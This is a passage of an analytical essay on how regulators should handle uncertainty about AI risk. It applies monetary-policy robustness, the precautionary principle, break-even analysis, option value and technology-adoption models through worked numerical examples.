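Giannoni's central bank has two targets and does not know how far it must move from one to get closer to the other. In Barlevy's simple version, a shock pushes inflation 10 points above target, and the bank can lower it only by reducing output. If each point of lost output lowers inflation by 1 point, and the bank cares equally about both targets, it should accept 5 points of excess inflation and 5 points of lost output.

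Now suppose that a point of lost output might lower inflation by as little as half a point. Holding inflation to 5 points could then mean losing 10 points of output. The minimax bank plans for this unfavourable rate and accepts 8 points of inflation, and so loses at most 4 points of output.

Barlevy describes this as a more aggressive policy because the bank protects output more strongly, but it is also less aggressive on inflation. When a policy has more than one target, the meaning of a "forceful" response is often unclear until someone says which target it serves. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator that did not know how much useful innovation it would lose for each unit of harm prevented should protect innovation more firmly and tolerate more harm. People who invoke the worst case in AI policy usually have the opposite in mind, because they are thinking of the worst harm rather than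 the worst trade-off between preventing harm and keeping benefits.

### How the description of the doubt changes the answer

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, returned to the two-equation model of the US economy to find out why robust rules had been so forceful. They estimated several kinds of uncertainty together, including errors in the model's parameters, persistent shocks and data that statisticians later revise. Then they looked at which possible errors did the most damage.

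In many cases these were very slow movements. The model assumes that inflation keeps rising for as long as output stays above its sustainable level, unless the central bank reacts strongly enough. The size of this lasting effect is poorly measured but greatly affects the losses. When Onatski and Williams considered only doubts about movements lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle, the robust rules became less forceful, and the minimax rule changed the most.

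They argue for giving the slow movements less weight, since economists built the model to explain short-run ups and downs and it explains little about the long run. Preparing for one kind of surprise can also leave a policymaker more exposed to another. In their example, a rule that is robust to any shock up to a certain size fails badly when one of the model's parameters changes slightly. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen of the Federal Reserve Board likewise found that guarding against the worst errors in a model's dynamics led to less aggressive policy, close to what the Fed seemed to be doing already.

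Uncertainty about one measure can justify a weaker response to it and a stronger response to another. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* describes a study by Peersman and Smets of how a central bank should react when it measures the output gap badly. The best response to the output gap fell from 1.58 to 1.41, but the best response to inflation, which the bank could measure well, rose from 1.53 to 1.65. Another study found that both should fall, so this is not a general rule. Still, an AI regulator that loses confidence in pre-release tests might reasonably react more strongly to something it can observe better, such as confirmed incidents.

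### When the public expects a timid central bank

Dupraz and colleagues describe a danger that the examples so far leave out. Firms that expect a central bank to respond timidly make its problem larger, and the earlier numbers show how much larger it can get.

Return to the case where the expected effect is 2, give or take 1, and a shock will push inflation 10 units above target. Brainard's formula says to respond with 4, which leaves inflation 2 units too high on average. But suppose firms see the shock coming and know how the bank thinks:

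1. They expect inflation to end up 2 units too high, and raise their prices accordingly. The problem grows from 10 to 12.
2. The bank again closes 80% of the gap, this time with a response of 4.8. That leaves inflation 2.4 units too high.
3. Firms expect this too, so the problem grows to 12.4, and so on.

The process settles when the problem reaches 12.5. The bank then responds with 5, inflation is still 2.5 units too high, and the average loss is about 31. If firms had trusted the bank to ignore its doubts, it would also have responded with 5, but they would have expected it to hit the target on average, and the average loss would have been 25. The gap widens as doubt grows. If the effect is 2 give or take 2, the cautious bank again responds with 5, but inflation is 10 units too high and the average loss is 200, compared with 100 for a bank trusted to ignore its doubts.

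Dupraz and colleagues call this the *cautiousness bias*. It arises because the bank decides afresh each time, taking the public's expectations as given. A smaller response is then the better choice, so promising to be bold is not enough, and the bank needs some way to bind itself. One solution in the model is to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. The more shocks the public can foresee, the less the central banker should worry about uncertainty.

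When a shock surprises the public, expectations have no time to adjust, and Brainard's smaller response is still best. If people learn about the shock gradually, the bank can respond less at first but has to make up for it later. In another version, where firms look ahead to future inflation, the bank always responds somewhat less than fully, but the difference can be tiny. If uncertainty alone would cut the response to 75% of the full one, and 95% of the shock carries over each quarter, the bank's response is about 98% of the full one.

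The finding is theoretical. The Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a short summary of the research, says the model is too simplified to estimate how much harm following Brainard's principle does in practice. It adds that central banks may have other reasons to move gradually, such as avoiding trouble in the financial system.

### Would AI developers behave in the same way?

Dupraz and colleagues write only about inflation, so it is an inference that AI developers would also spend less on safety if they expected a timid regulator. The inference is plausible because developers decide years ahead how many people to hire for safety work and how to build their models. They would also have plenty of warning, because legislatures usually debate AI rules in public for months before passing them.

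The answer depends mainly on how strongly expectations feed back into the problem. In the inflation example, each percentage point of inflation that firms expect adds a full point to actual inflation. The link is probably weaker for AI, because developers have other reasons to make their models safe, including lawsuits, customers and the opinions of their staff.

Suppose each unit of harm that developers expect the regulator to tolerate adds only half a unit to the problem. With the numbers above, the regulator would end up with a response of 4.4 and miss its target by 2.2. Its average loss would be 24.7, slightly less than the 25 from ignoring its doubts. The two policies have the same average loss when each unit of expected harm adds about 0.53 units to the problem. Below that, holding back is still better, although it reduces the loss by less than Brainard's formula implies.

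Nobody knows where AI falls on this scale. Developers who expect strict rules might even hurry to release their models before the rules take effect, which could reverse the feedback. The argument is strongest for decisions that are expensive to reverse and depend mainly on what the law will require, such as whether to build secure facilities for storing model weights. It is weaker for safeguards that customers would demand anyway.

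### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The argument from persistence applies if AI capabilities reinforce themselves, for example if each generation of models helps to build the next. Any danger the regulator doesn't contain this year would then carry over into next year's models. As the highest plausible rate of carry-over approaches 100%, the minimax response moves toward the top of the range. If the range is 50% to 99%, the minimax response is 92%, well above the midpoint of about 75%. If the rate might exceed 100%, the problem could grow by itself and would eventually do unlimited damage unless the response was strong enough to stop it.

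This is a serious argument for a larger response, but it has the weakness that Onatski and Williams found in monetary policy: the answer depends almost entirely on the top of the range, which has the least evidence behind it. Their remedy was to set slow, long-run movements aside, but that would make little sense in AI, where compounding growth is one of the main worries. A regulator can do better by asking what exactly carries over, because growing capabilities produce growing harm only if defences fail to keep up. Some evidence on whether they are keeping up will arrive long before anyone can measure the long-run growth rate.

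Barlevy's example with a response of 6.7 matches a situation in which rules are more likely to prove too weak than too strong. There is some reason to think AI rules are like this. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that other companies can modify a model after its release, adding capabilities or weakening its safety features. This can make rules for the original developer ineffective. It is harder to see why a rule would prevent several times more harm than expected. But a rule that prevents too little harm can still have excessive side effects. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating all the companies that modify models could stifle innovation. Making a weak rule stricter is therefore a good response only if the stricter rule applies to the companies that were escaping it.

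Under minimax, it seems best to do nothing when rules might backfire, but Barlevy's model assumes that a policy that backfires does so at every strength, which is not always true. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

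An example with invented numbers shows how a weak rule can do harm. Suppose two companies contribute to a product, and each earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the second company to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the product's current level. The first company can then add nothing, knowing that the law will force the second to reach 1.6 by itself. The first company's profit rises to 3.2, the second's falls to 0.64, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

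The effect disappears if the rule is weaker or stronger. A minimum of 1.2 changes nothing, because the first company would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum of 2.4 raises safety to 2.4 but leaves the second company with no profit. Regulating both companies works best in this example. If the first company must reach at least 1.2 and the final product at least 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each company's profit rises from 3 to 3.36. Both gain because each can now rely on the other to do its part.

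This is only a model, in which safety is a single number that everyone can measure. But Brainard's argument relies on two thirds of a policy having two thirds of the effect, and that isn't true here. A regulator that was unsure about the 2.4 minimum for the second company and cut it by a third, to 1.6, would end up with less safety than if it had done nothing. Before weakening a rule because it might backfire, a regulator should check whether the danger comes from the rule being too weak or aimed at the wrong company.

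Other rules could backfire however strict or mild they are. For example, restricting access to a model would backfire if the model helped defenders more than attackers. Uncertainty about whether a rule would backfire is a much better reason to hold back.

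## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify strict precaution?

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. West Germany built its environmental policy around it in the 1970s, and it later spread into treaties and EU law. It has more than twenty versions, which differ greatly in how much they require.

### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle allows governments to act before they have proof. Its standard statement is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

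The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists adopted such a version at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, without the Rio Declaration's conditions about cost and serious damage. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should stop until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto (2025) points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that this standard, read literally, demands 100% certainty, more than a criminal court needs to convict someone.

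The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before they will pay for precautions. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that people should not take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

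Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, scientists engineered golden rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and Broughel's *Rules for Robots* cites estimates that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. An official who followed the strong form would have to ban the rice because nobody had proved it safe. But the strong form would also forbid the ban, because children who lack vitamin A can go blind or die. The same problem arises with an AI model that might help someone build a weapon but might also help find a drug.

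Sunstein thinks people who find clear guidance in the strong form of the precautionary principle are looking at only some of the risks. They pay more attention to the harm a new technology might do than to the benefits they would miss without it, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. Governments also guard against some risks more than others. Europe has taken more precautions than the United States over hormones in beef, but fewer over mad cow disease.

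This objection defeats a rule that treats every possible harm alike, but it is much weaker against a regulator that is willing to estimate how large the harms are on each side.

### What the decision rules recommend

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. With invented numbers, the losses are:

| | The technology is dangerous | The technology is benign |
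|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 0 |
| Restriction | 20 | 10 |

Suppose that without a restriction, the loss is 100 if the danger is real and zero if it isn't. With the restriction, the loss is 20 if the danger is real and 10 if it isn't. If p is the chance of danger, the expected loss is 100p without the restriction and 20p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 10p, with it. The restriction has the lower expected loss when the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 9, or about 11%.

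Minimax favours the restriction because the worst loss is 20 with it and 100 without it. Minimax regret gives the same result, because failing to restrict a dangerous technology increases the loss by 80, while restricting a benign one increases it by only 10. Neither rule uses p, so both would favour the restriction even if the chance of danger were one in a million, provided the regulator counted danger as a real possibility.

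Now suppose the restriction backfires by holding back the most careful developer, and a less careful rival takes the lead. If the technology is dangerous, the loss with the restriction is now 110 instead of 20. Minimax then rules out the restriction, because the loss without it is only 100. Every other sensible rule also rules it out, since the restriction now leads to a worse result whether or not the technology is dangerous.

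More realistically, the restriction *might* backfire. Under minimax, the regulator should still not restrict, however unlikely a backfire is, because the worst case is still a loss of 110. Under minimax regret, the regulator should still restrict, because the regret is only 10 if the restriction backfires, but 80 if the regulator doesn't restrict and the restriction would have worked. Under expected loss, the choice depends on the odds. If the restriction has an even chance of backfiring when the technology is dangerous, restricting is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 2 in 9 (about 22%). If it would backfire eight times out of nine, restricting is never worthwhile.

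People who want strict AI rules often appeal to the worst case, and so do people who fear that such rules would let someone reckless take the lead. Minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, can't settle their disagreement because each side can describe a worst case slightly worse than the other's.

### A narrower rule for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all.

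The first two reasons are corrections for common mistakes, and a regulator that minimised expected loss could accept both. Only the third gives a reason to use a different decision rule. The philosopher John Rawls had set out when choosing by the worst case is reasonable, and Stephen Gardiner later applied Rawls's conditions to precaution:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
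- The people choosing care little about what they could gain above the safe option.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Almost everyone would take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

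For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warns that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems if it also eliminates very large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. A general halt to AI development might do both. A rule against releasing a model that gives step-by-step help with making a pathogen is much closer to Gardiner's example, because most users would lose very little. Even Broughel, who opposes most precautionary AI rules, thinks strict controls are reasonable where a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is easy access to methods for making dangerous pathogens.

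### Break-even analysis

A regulator that cannot estimate a probability can often still judge whether it is above or below a given level. Break-even analysis finds the level at which a rule becomes worthwhile, such as the 1 in 9 above.

Suppose an AI testing rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the annual chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.4%. If the rule would cut that chance by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 2%. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability might well agree that it is above 0.4%, or at least know that this is what they disagree about.

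The method also works with ranges. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators don't need to know where in that range the benefits lie, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a use of AI that costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits.

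Break-even analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap widely. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or far more, and nobody can say which values are more likely, there is no break-even point to compare them with. Frontier AI as a whole is probably in this position, though many individual rules are not. Gibson and Tang, who study how to assess AI regulation at the Harvard Kennedy School, recommend break-even analysis among other methods. Because the possible harm is close to existential, they would also err on the side of caution, while keeping the rules open to revision.

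### When the expected loss has no limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change, known as the dismal theorem, that seems to require strict precaution. In plain terms, if losses can grow without limit and their probability falls too slowly as they grow, the expected loss is infinite.

A loss of 10 with a probability of 1 in 10 adds 1 to the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large is always one-twentieth as likely, a loss of 100 adds 0.5, a loss of 1,000 adds 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. But if it is always one-tenth as likely, the total grows without limit, because each larger loss adds another 1, however improbable it is.

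Weitzman expected the second pattern because extreme events are too rare to provide much data on their probability. The resulting uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be if the spread were known. Weitzman also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay almost any price to make the worst outcomes less likely.

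William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under these special assumptions, and that the welfare assumption is hard to believe. It implies that a society would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction. People do not make such sacrifices to guard against asteroids, and few would want their government to.

Putting a limit on the largest possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but the answer may then depend on the limit. For example, if each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely, raising the limit from 10 million to 10 billion makes the expected loss about eight times as large. For AI, the limit depends on how bad human extinction would be, including whether to count the people who would otherwise have been born, and there is no agreed number for how bad it would be.

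The theorem is also less useful to advocates of restriction than it looks. If a restriction could itself make the worst outcomes more likely, then restricting and not restricting both have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses can't show which is better. Sunstein found the same paralysis in the strong precautionary principle.

Broughel compares arguments of this kind to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward. Broughel would demand evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. That demand is fair when an argument relies on a one-in-a-billion chance. But many people who worry about AI think the chance of catastrophe is several percent or more, and at that level an ordinary comparison of expected losses can justify expensive rules without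 assuming an infinite loss. No one can demonstrate extinction before it happens, so the evidence that can arrive in time is about the steps toward it, such as whether models have dangerous abilities and whether safeguards hold.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones treats extinction as a very large but finite loss. In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

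One more year of AI gains 10% of a year's consumption and puts 1% of everyone's life at stake. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value rises until it reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

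| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half of the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics (first row), a one in three chance of extinction is acceptable. The values in the second and third rows are also well within the range economists use. The assumptions about AI are the same in every row, so people who agree completely about the technology could still disagree by a factor of more than ten about how much risk to take. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six, so in this model society should never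 start.

The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer, because we are then weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction, and the value of extra consumption matters much less. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and also discount the future by 1% a year. If AI halved the death rate and changed nothing else, it would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. Without discounting, the figure would be 50%.

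*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a planner who discounts the future may prefer faster growth now even if extinction is certain to follow eventually. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the discount rate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the prospect of longer lives could justify a high risk of catastrophe. He compares developing superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine. If people have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400, developing it increases their expected lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

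That figure compares superintelligence with never having it, but most proposed restrictions would delay it, which changes the calculation considerably. Somewhat under 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of those people, a year's delay would lose somewhat under 1% of the lives at stake, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety improving over time. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because safety work may be most productive during that pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

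Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a few years' delay would prevent almost none. But people would still die during a delay, and a regulator that ignores those deaths makes the mistake Sunstein described of looking at the risks on only one side.

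### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they say is now a general principle of international law, combined with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

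The legal status of the precautionary principle is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact contours are too. Their argument would also leave governments a lot of freedom, including the freedom to adopt fairly mild rules on AI. They rely on a version of the principle close to Rio's, which tells states not to use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A state could meet that duty in several ways. Sunstein borrows a list from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that runs from permitting regulation, through safety margins and the best available safeguards, to prohibition, and adds a version that requires only disclosure. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence supports more research, stronger evidence supports disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports controls.

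Critics of precaution think that even mild rules could go wrong. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell says that uncertainty is "a two-sided thing", since unexpected outcomes can be benefits as well as harms. Howell's example of a misdirected rule is the requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of early cars. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although cars were easier to control, and pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car. AI rules could give a similar false sense of security.

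This is a good reason to check what a rule protects against. Howell's evidence that AI was doing little harm is weaker. It is mainly a count of 123 harmful incidents in 2023, which is tiny compared with the number of people using AI. We can infer little about rare catastrophes from a low count of ordinary accidents, and nothing about models that did not exist yet.

Broughel argues more broadly for resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with problems as they appear. He lists eight scenarios, which differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how dangerous it is and how much prevention would cost. Resilience is clearly better in four and prevention in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting scenarios treats them as equally important. One of the four undecided scenarios combines an existential risk with an inexpensive way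 to prevent it, and a regulator that thought this scenario likely would have little reason to consider the other seven. Broughel's point that a pause might give malicious actors the upper hand is more persuasive, because it describes the backfiring case in the loss table.

Industry groups have proposed an "innovation principle" to counterbalance precaution. Under its weak form, officials should take full account of how a rule would affect innovation. Under its strongest form, innovation should continue unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, since both amount to counting the losses from restricting something harmless as well as from allowing something harmful. The strong forms conflict because each gives one kind of loss absolute priority over the other.

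Kaivanto turns the weak forms into a rule for using evidence. A regulator should restrict a technology if the evidence is more likely to appear when the technology is dangerous than when it is benign, by at least this factor:

(chance it is benign / chance it is dangerous) × (cost of a needless restriction / cost of a missed danger)

The original loss table assigns a loss of 10 to a needless restriction and 80 to a missed danger. With those losses, a regulator that initially puts the chance of danger at 1% should restrict only when the evidence is at least about 12 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A regulator that starts at 20% should restrict unless the evidence is more than twice as likely if there is no danger.

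Now suppose the tests are so poor that no result is more than 1.5 times as likely under one answer as under the other. The first regulator will allow the technology and the second will restrict it, whatever the tests show. Kaivanto expects the same polarisation when people stop trusting the science. Better tests would make both regulators respond to the same evidence.

The formula requires the regulator to list the losses from both mistakes. Kaivanto thinks this is feasible for a particular product, which a regulator can try out on a small scale under supervision. It is not feasible for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. A health regulator could use the formula to decide whether hospitals may use a model to read scans, but the formula would help much less in deciding whether a developer may release the model at all.

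## Is it better to wait and learn before regulating?

A regulator with poor evidence can sometimes get better evidence by waiting, but harm or lost benefits may build up in the meantime. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to weigh the two for wild land, which is hard to restore once developed. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed a company deciding whether to build a factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proved that the two theories give the same value for waiting. Economists call this *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

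### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish a model's weights this year or make it wait until next year. Publication is irreversible. In this invented example, publishing now brings a benefit of 10 this year. From next year on, publication brings a further benefit of 60 if the model is harmless, which has a 70% chance, or a loss of 100 if it is dangerous.

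Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 22 on average. That is better than never publishing, so a government that compared only those two choices would allow it. But if a year of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, the government could wait and allow publication only if the model is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average, so the government should wait.

The option value is 30, the difference between 42 and the 12 that the government would get if it waited and learned nothing. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 10. If that benefit were more than 30, the government should allow publication at once, even though nobody could undo it. Option value is never negative, but other items in the calculation can outweigh it, a point on which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

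Waiting is valuable only if the government learns something and can still use what it learns. If the tests revealed nothing, the government would lose 10 by waiting. If it could withdraw the model later, it should allow publication now and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. That policy is worth 52. Real tests are imperfect, and with these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if a year of testing has more than a one in three chance of exposing a dangerous model.

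### Rules can be hard to reverse too

This argument can support waiting to restrict a technology as well as restricting it until more is known. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs the sunk costs of a regulation, which are a reason to wait, against the "sunk benefits" of avoiding permanent damage, which are a reason to regulate sooner. For example, a company that builds a testing facility to comply with a rule cannot get its money back if the government later repeals the rule.

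Suppose there is a 50% chance that a kind of AI system is dangerous. A licensing law would bring a net benefit of 5 in its first year. After that, it would be worth 40 if the systems are dangerous and −30 if they are harmless, because it would hold back useful products. By next year the legislature will know whether the systems are dangerous.

| | Pass the law now | Wait a year, then pass it if needed |
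|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeal the law | 10 | 20 |
| The legislature can easily repeal the law after a year | 25 | 20 |
| Nobody can repeal the law, and a year's delay cuts its later benefit from 40 to 15 | 10 | 7.5 |

In the first row the legislature should wait, because it might be stuck with a bad law. In the second it should act now, because it can drop the law if the systems prove harmless. In the third it should also act now, because much of the harm would be permanent by the time it knew the systems were harmful.

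If the stakes are otherwise similar, regulators should therefore be more cautious about whichever choice is harder to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than a reporting requirement, so a regulator should be quicker to impose the requirement than to permit the publication. A ban on state AI laws could also be hard to reverse, even though it looks like a decision to leave things alone. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023) and would be unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with federal ones.

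According to Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the sunk costs of regulation often matter more than the permanence of the damage in models of environmental policy. That may not be true of AI. Power stations last for decades, so rules about them tie up a lot of money. Many AI rules require mainly staff time and computing, which a company can put to other uses if the rules are repealed.

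### How fast should a risky technology spread?

The examples so far involve one decision and one year of learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), studies a technology that spreads through a whole economy while people gradually learn about its dangers. Each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning. A disaster also does more harm when the technology is more capable.

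In this model, the longer we go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. After 10 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to 13%. After 20 years it is 8%, and after 40 years it is 3%.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is:

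chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if that happens

Sectors where misuse would do little damage pass this test first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years and the last after just over 40.

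With growth of 3.8% a year, the first sectors should switch to the technology after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster growth makes the technology attractive sooner in sectors where it can do little harm. Where it can do a lot of harm, the potential damage also grows faster, and most of the benefits are so far in the future that a delay sacrifices relatively little.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4% in this example. At that rate, permanent damage counts as 500 times the first year's damage if it grows by 3.8% a year, but only 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. A slightly higher discount rate would make the wait much shorter, so these dates are not reliable forecasts. The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption also holds only if the damage would exceed what the new technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster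 growth justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies in this model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose misuse in a sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and its companies would bear half of that damage. With the slower growth rate, the sector should switch after about 40 years, but its companies would switch after about 29. Sectors might also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a very harmful use might be among the first to spread.

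A tax can correct the timing of adoption if the government can set a different rate for each sector. In the example, the rate would start at about 71% of the sector's output and fall to about 12% by year 40 if no disaster had happened. Gradual adoption can therefore require very forceful policy. A single tax rate for all sectors could delay adoption but not change which sectors adopt first. To change that order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it.

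### Some harms appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He finds that if the harm comes to light only through real use, it can be better to adopt the technology sooner.

Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year and has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 30 a year. On average it loses 0.5 a year, so a regulator that could learn nothing more would forbid it. But if a year of full use would reveal whether it does harm, and the regulator could then withdraw the system, the regulator should allow it. The first year would still lose 0.5 on average, but there is a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second year, so the average total over the two years is 6. The trial is worthwhile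 as long as the chance of harm is below 50%.

If the regulator cannot withdraw the system, full use from the start loses 1 on average over the two years, but a smaller trial can still bring a net benefit. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm is proportional to use. The best choice is then to allow about 46% of full use in the first year and expand if no harm appears. With a 30% chance of harm, a regulator that could learn nothing would allow full use, while one that could learn from use would start with about 58%. Being able to learn from use therefore leads a pessimistic regulator to allow more use at first and an optimistic one to allow less.

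Environmental economists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that some facts can be learned only through development. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they thought this was unusual, because most of the uncertainty was about environmental damage or the value of what would be lost. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. They also asked how much development is needed to get the information. If a little is enough, learning by doing justifies only a small trial.

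Suppose that, in Gans's example, a trial with a tenth of the users had a 90% chance of exposing the harm. The trial would be worth about 5.1, compared with about 1 for starting with 46% of users, even if nobody could withdraw the system from those in the trial. Releasing a model to a small group first is valuable when the group is varied enough, and the regulator monitors it closely enough, to reveal most of what could go wrong.

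Some questions about AI can be answered before release, and others only through use. Researchers can test whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen before the public has access to it, and this should not be left to be discovered through use. But researchers cannot learn in a laboratory how years of access to chatbots will affect students, or how a social media algorithm will change the behaviour of millions of people. Gans notes that lab tests work well for drugs and buildings, where the process under study is the same in the laboratory as outside it. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response. A regulator that delays a product to learn about it should therefore be able to say who will study it, and how, while it is off the market.

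### A cap for a regulator that knows less than the company

In both of these models, the regulator knows as much as anyone else. But AI developers see their own systems first and may have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. *Robust Technology Regulation*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), asks what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The paper applies minimax by looking for the rule with the best worst-case result.

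They propose charging a fixed fee, leaving development untaxed up to a hard cap, and forbidding anything beyond it. To see why, suppose each further step in development benefits society by 10 if the technology is good and harms it by 40 if the technology is bad. Society should continue only while the chance that the technology is bad is below 20%. A company that receives the full benefit but bears only 10 of the 40 in harm would continue until that chance reached 50%.

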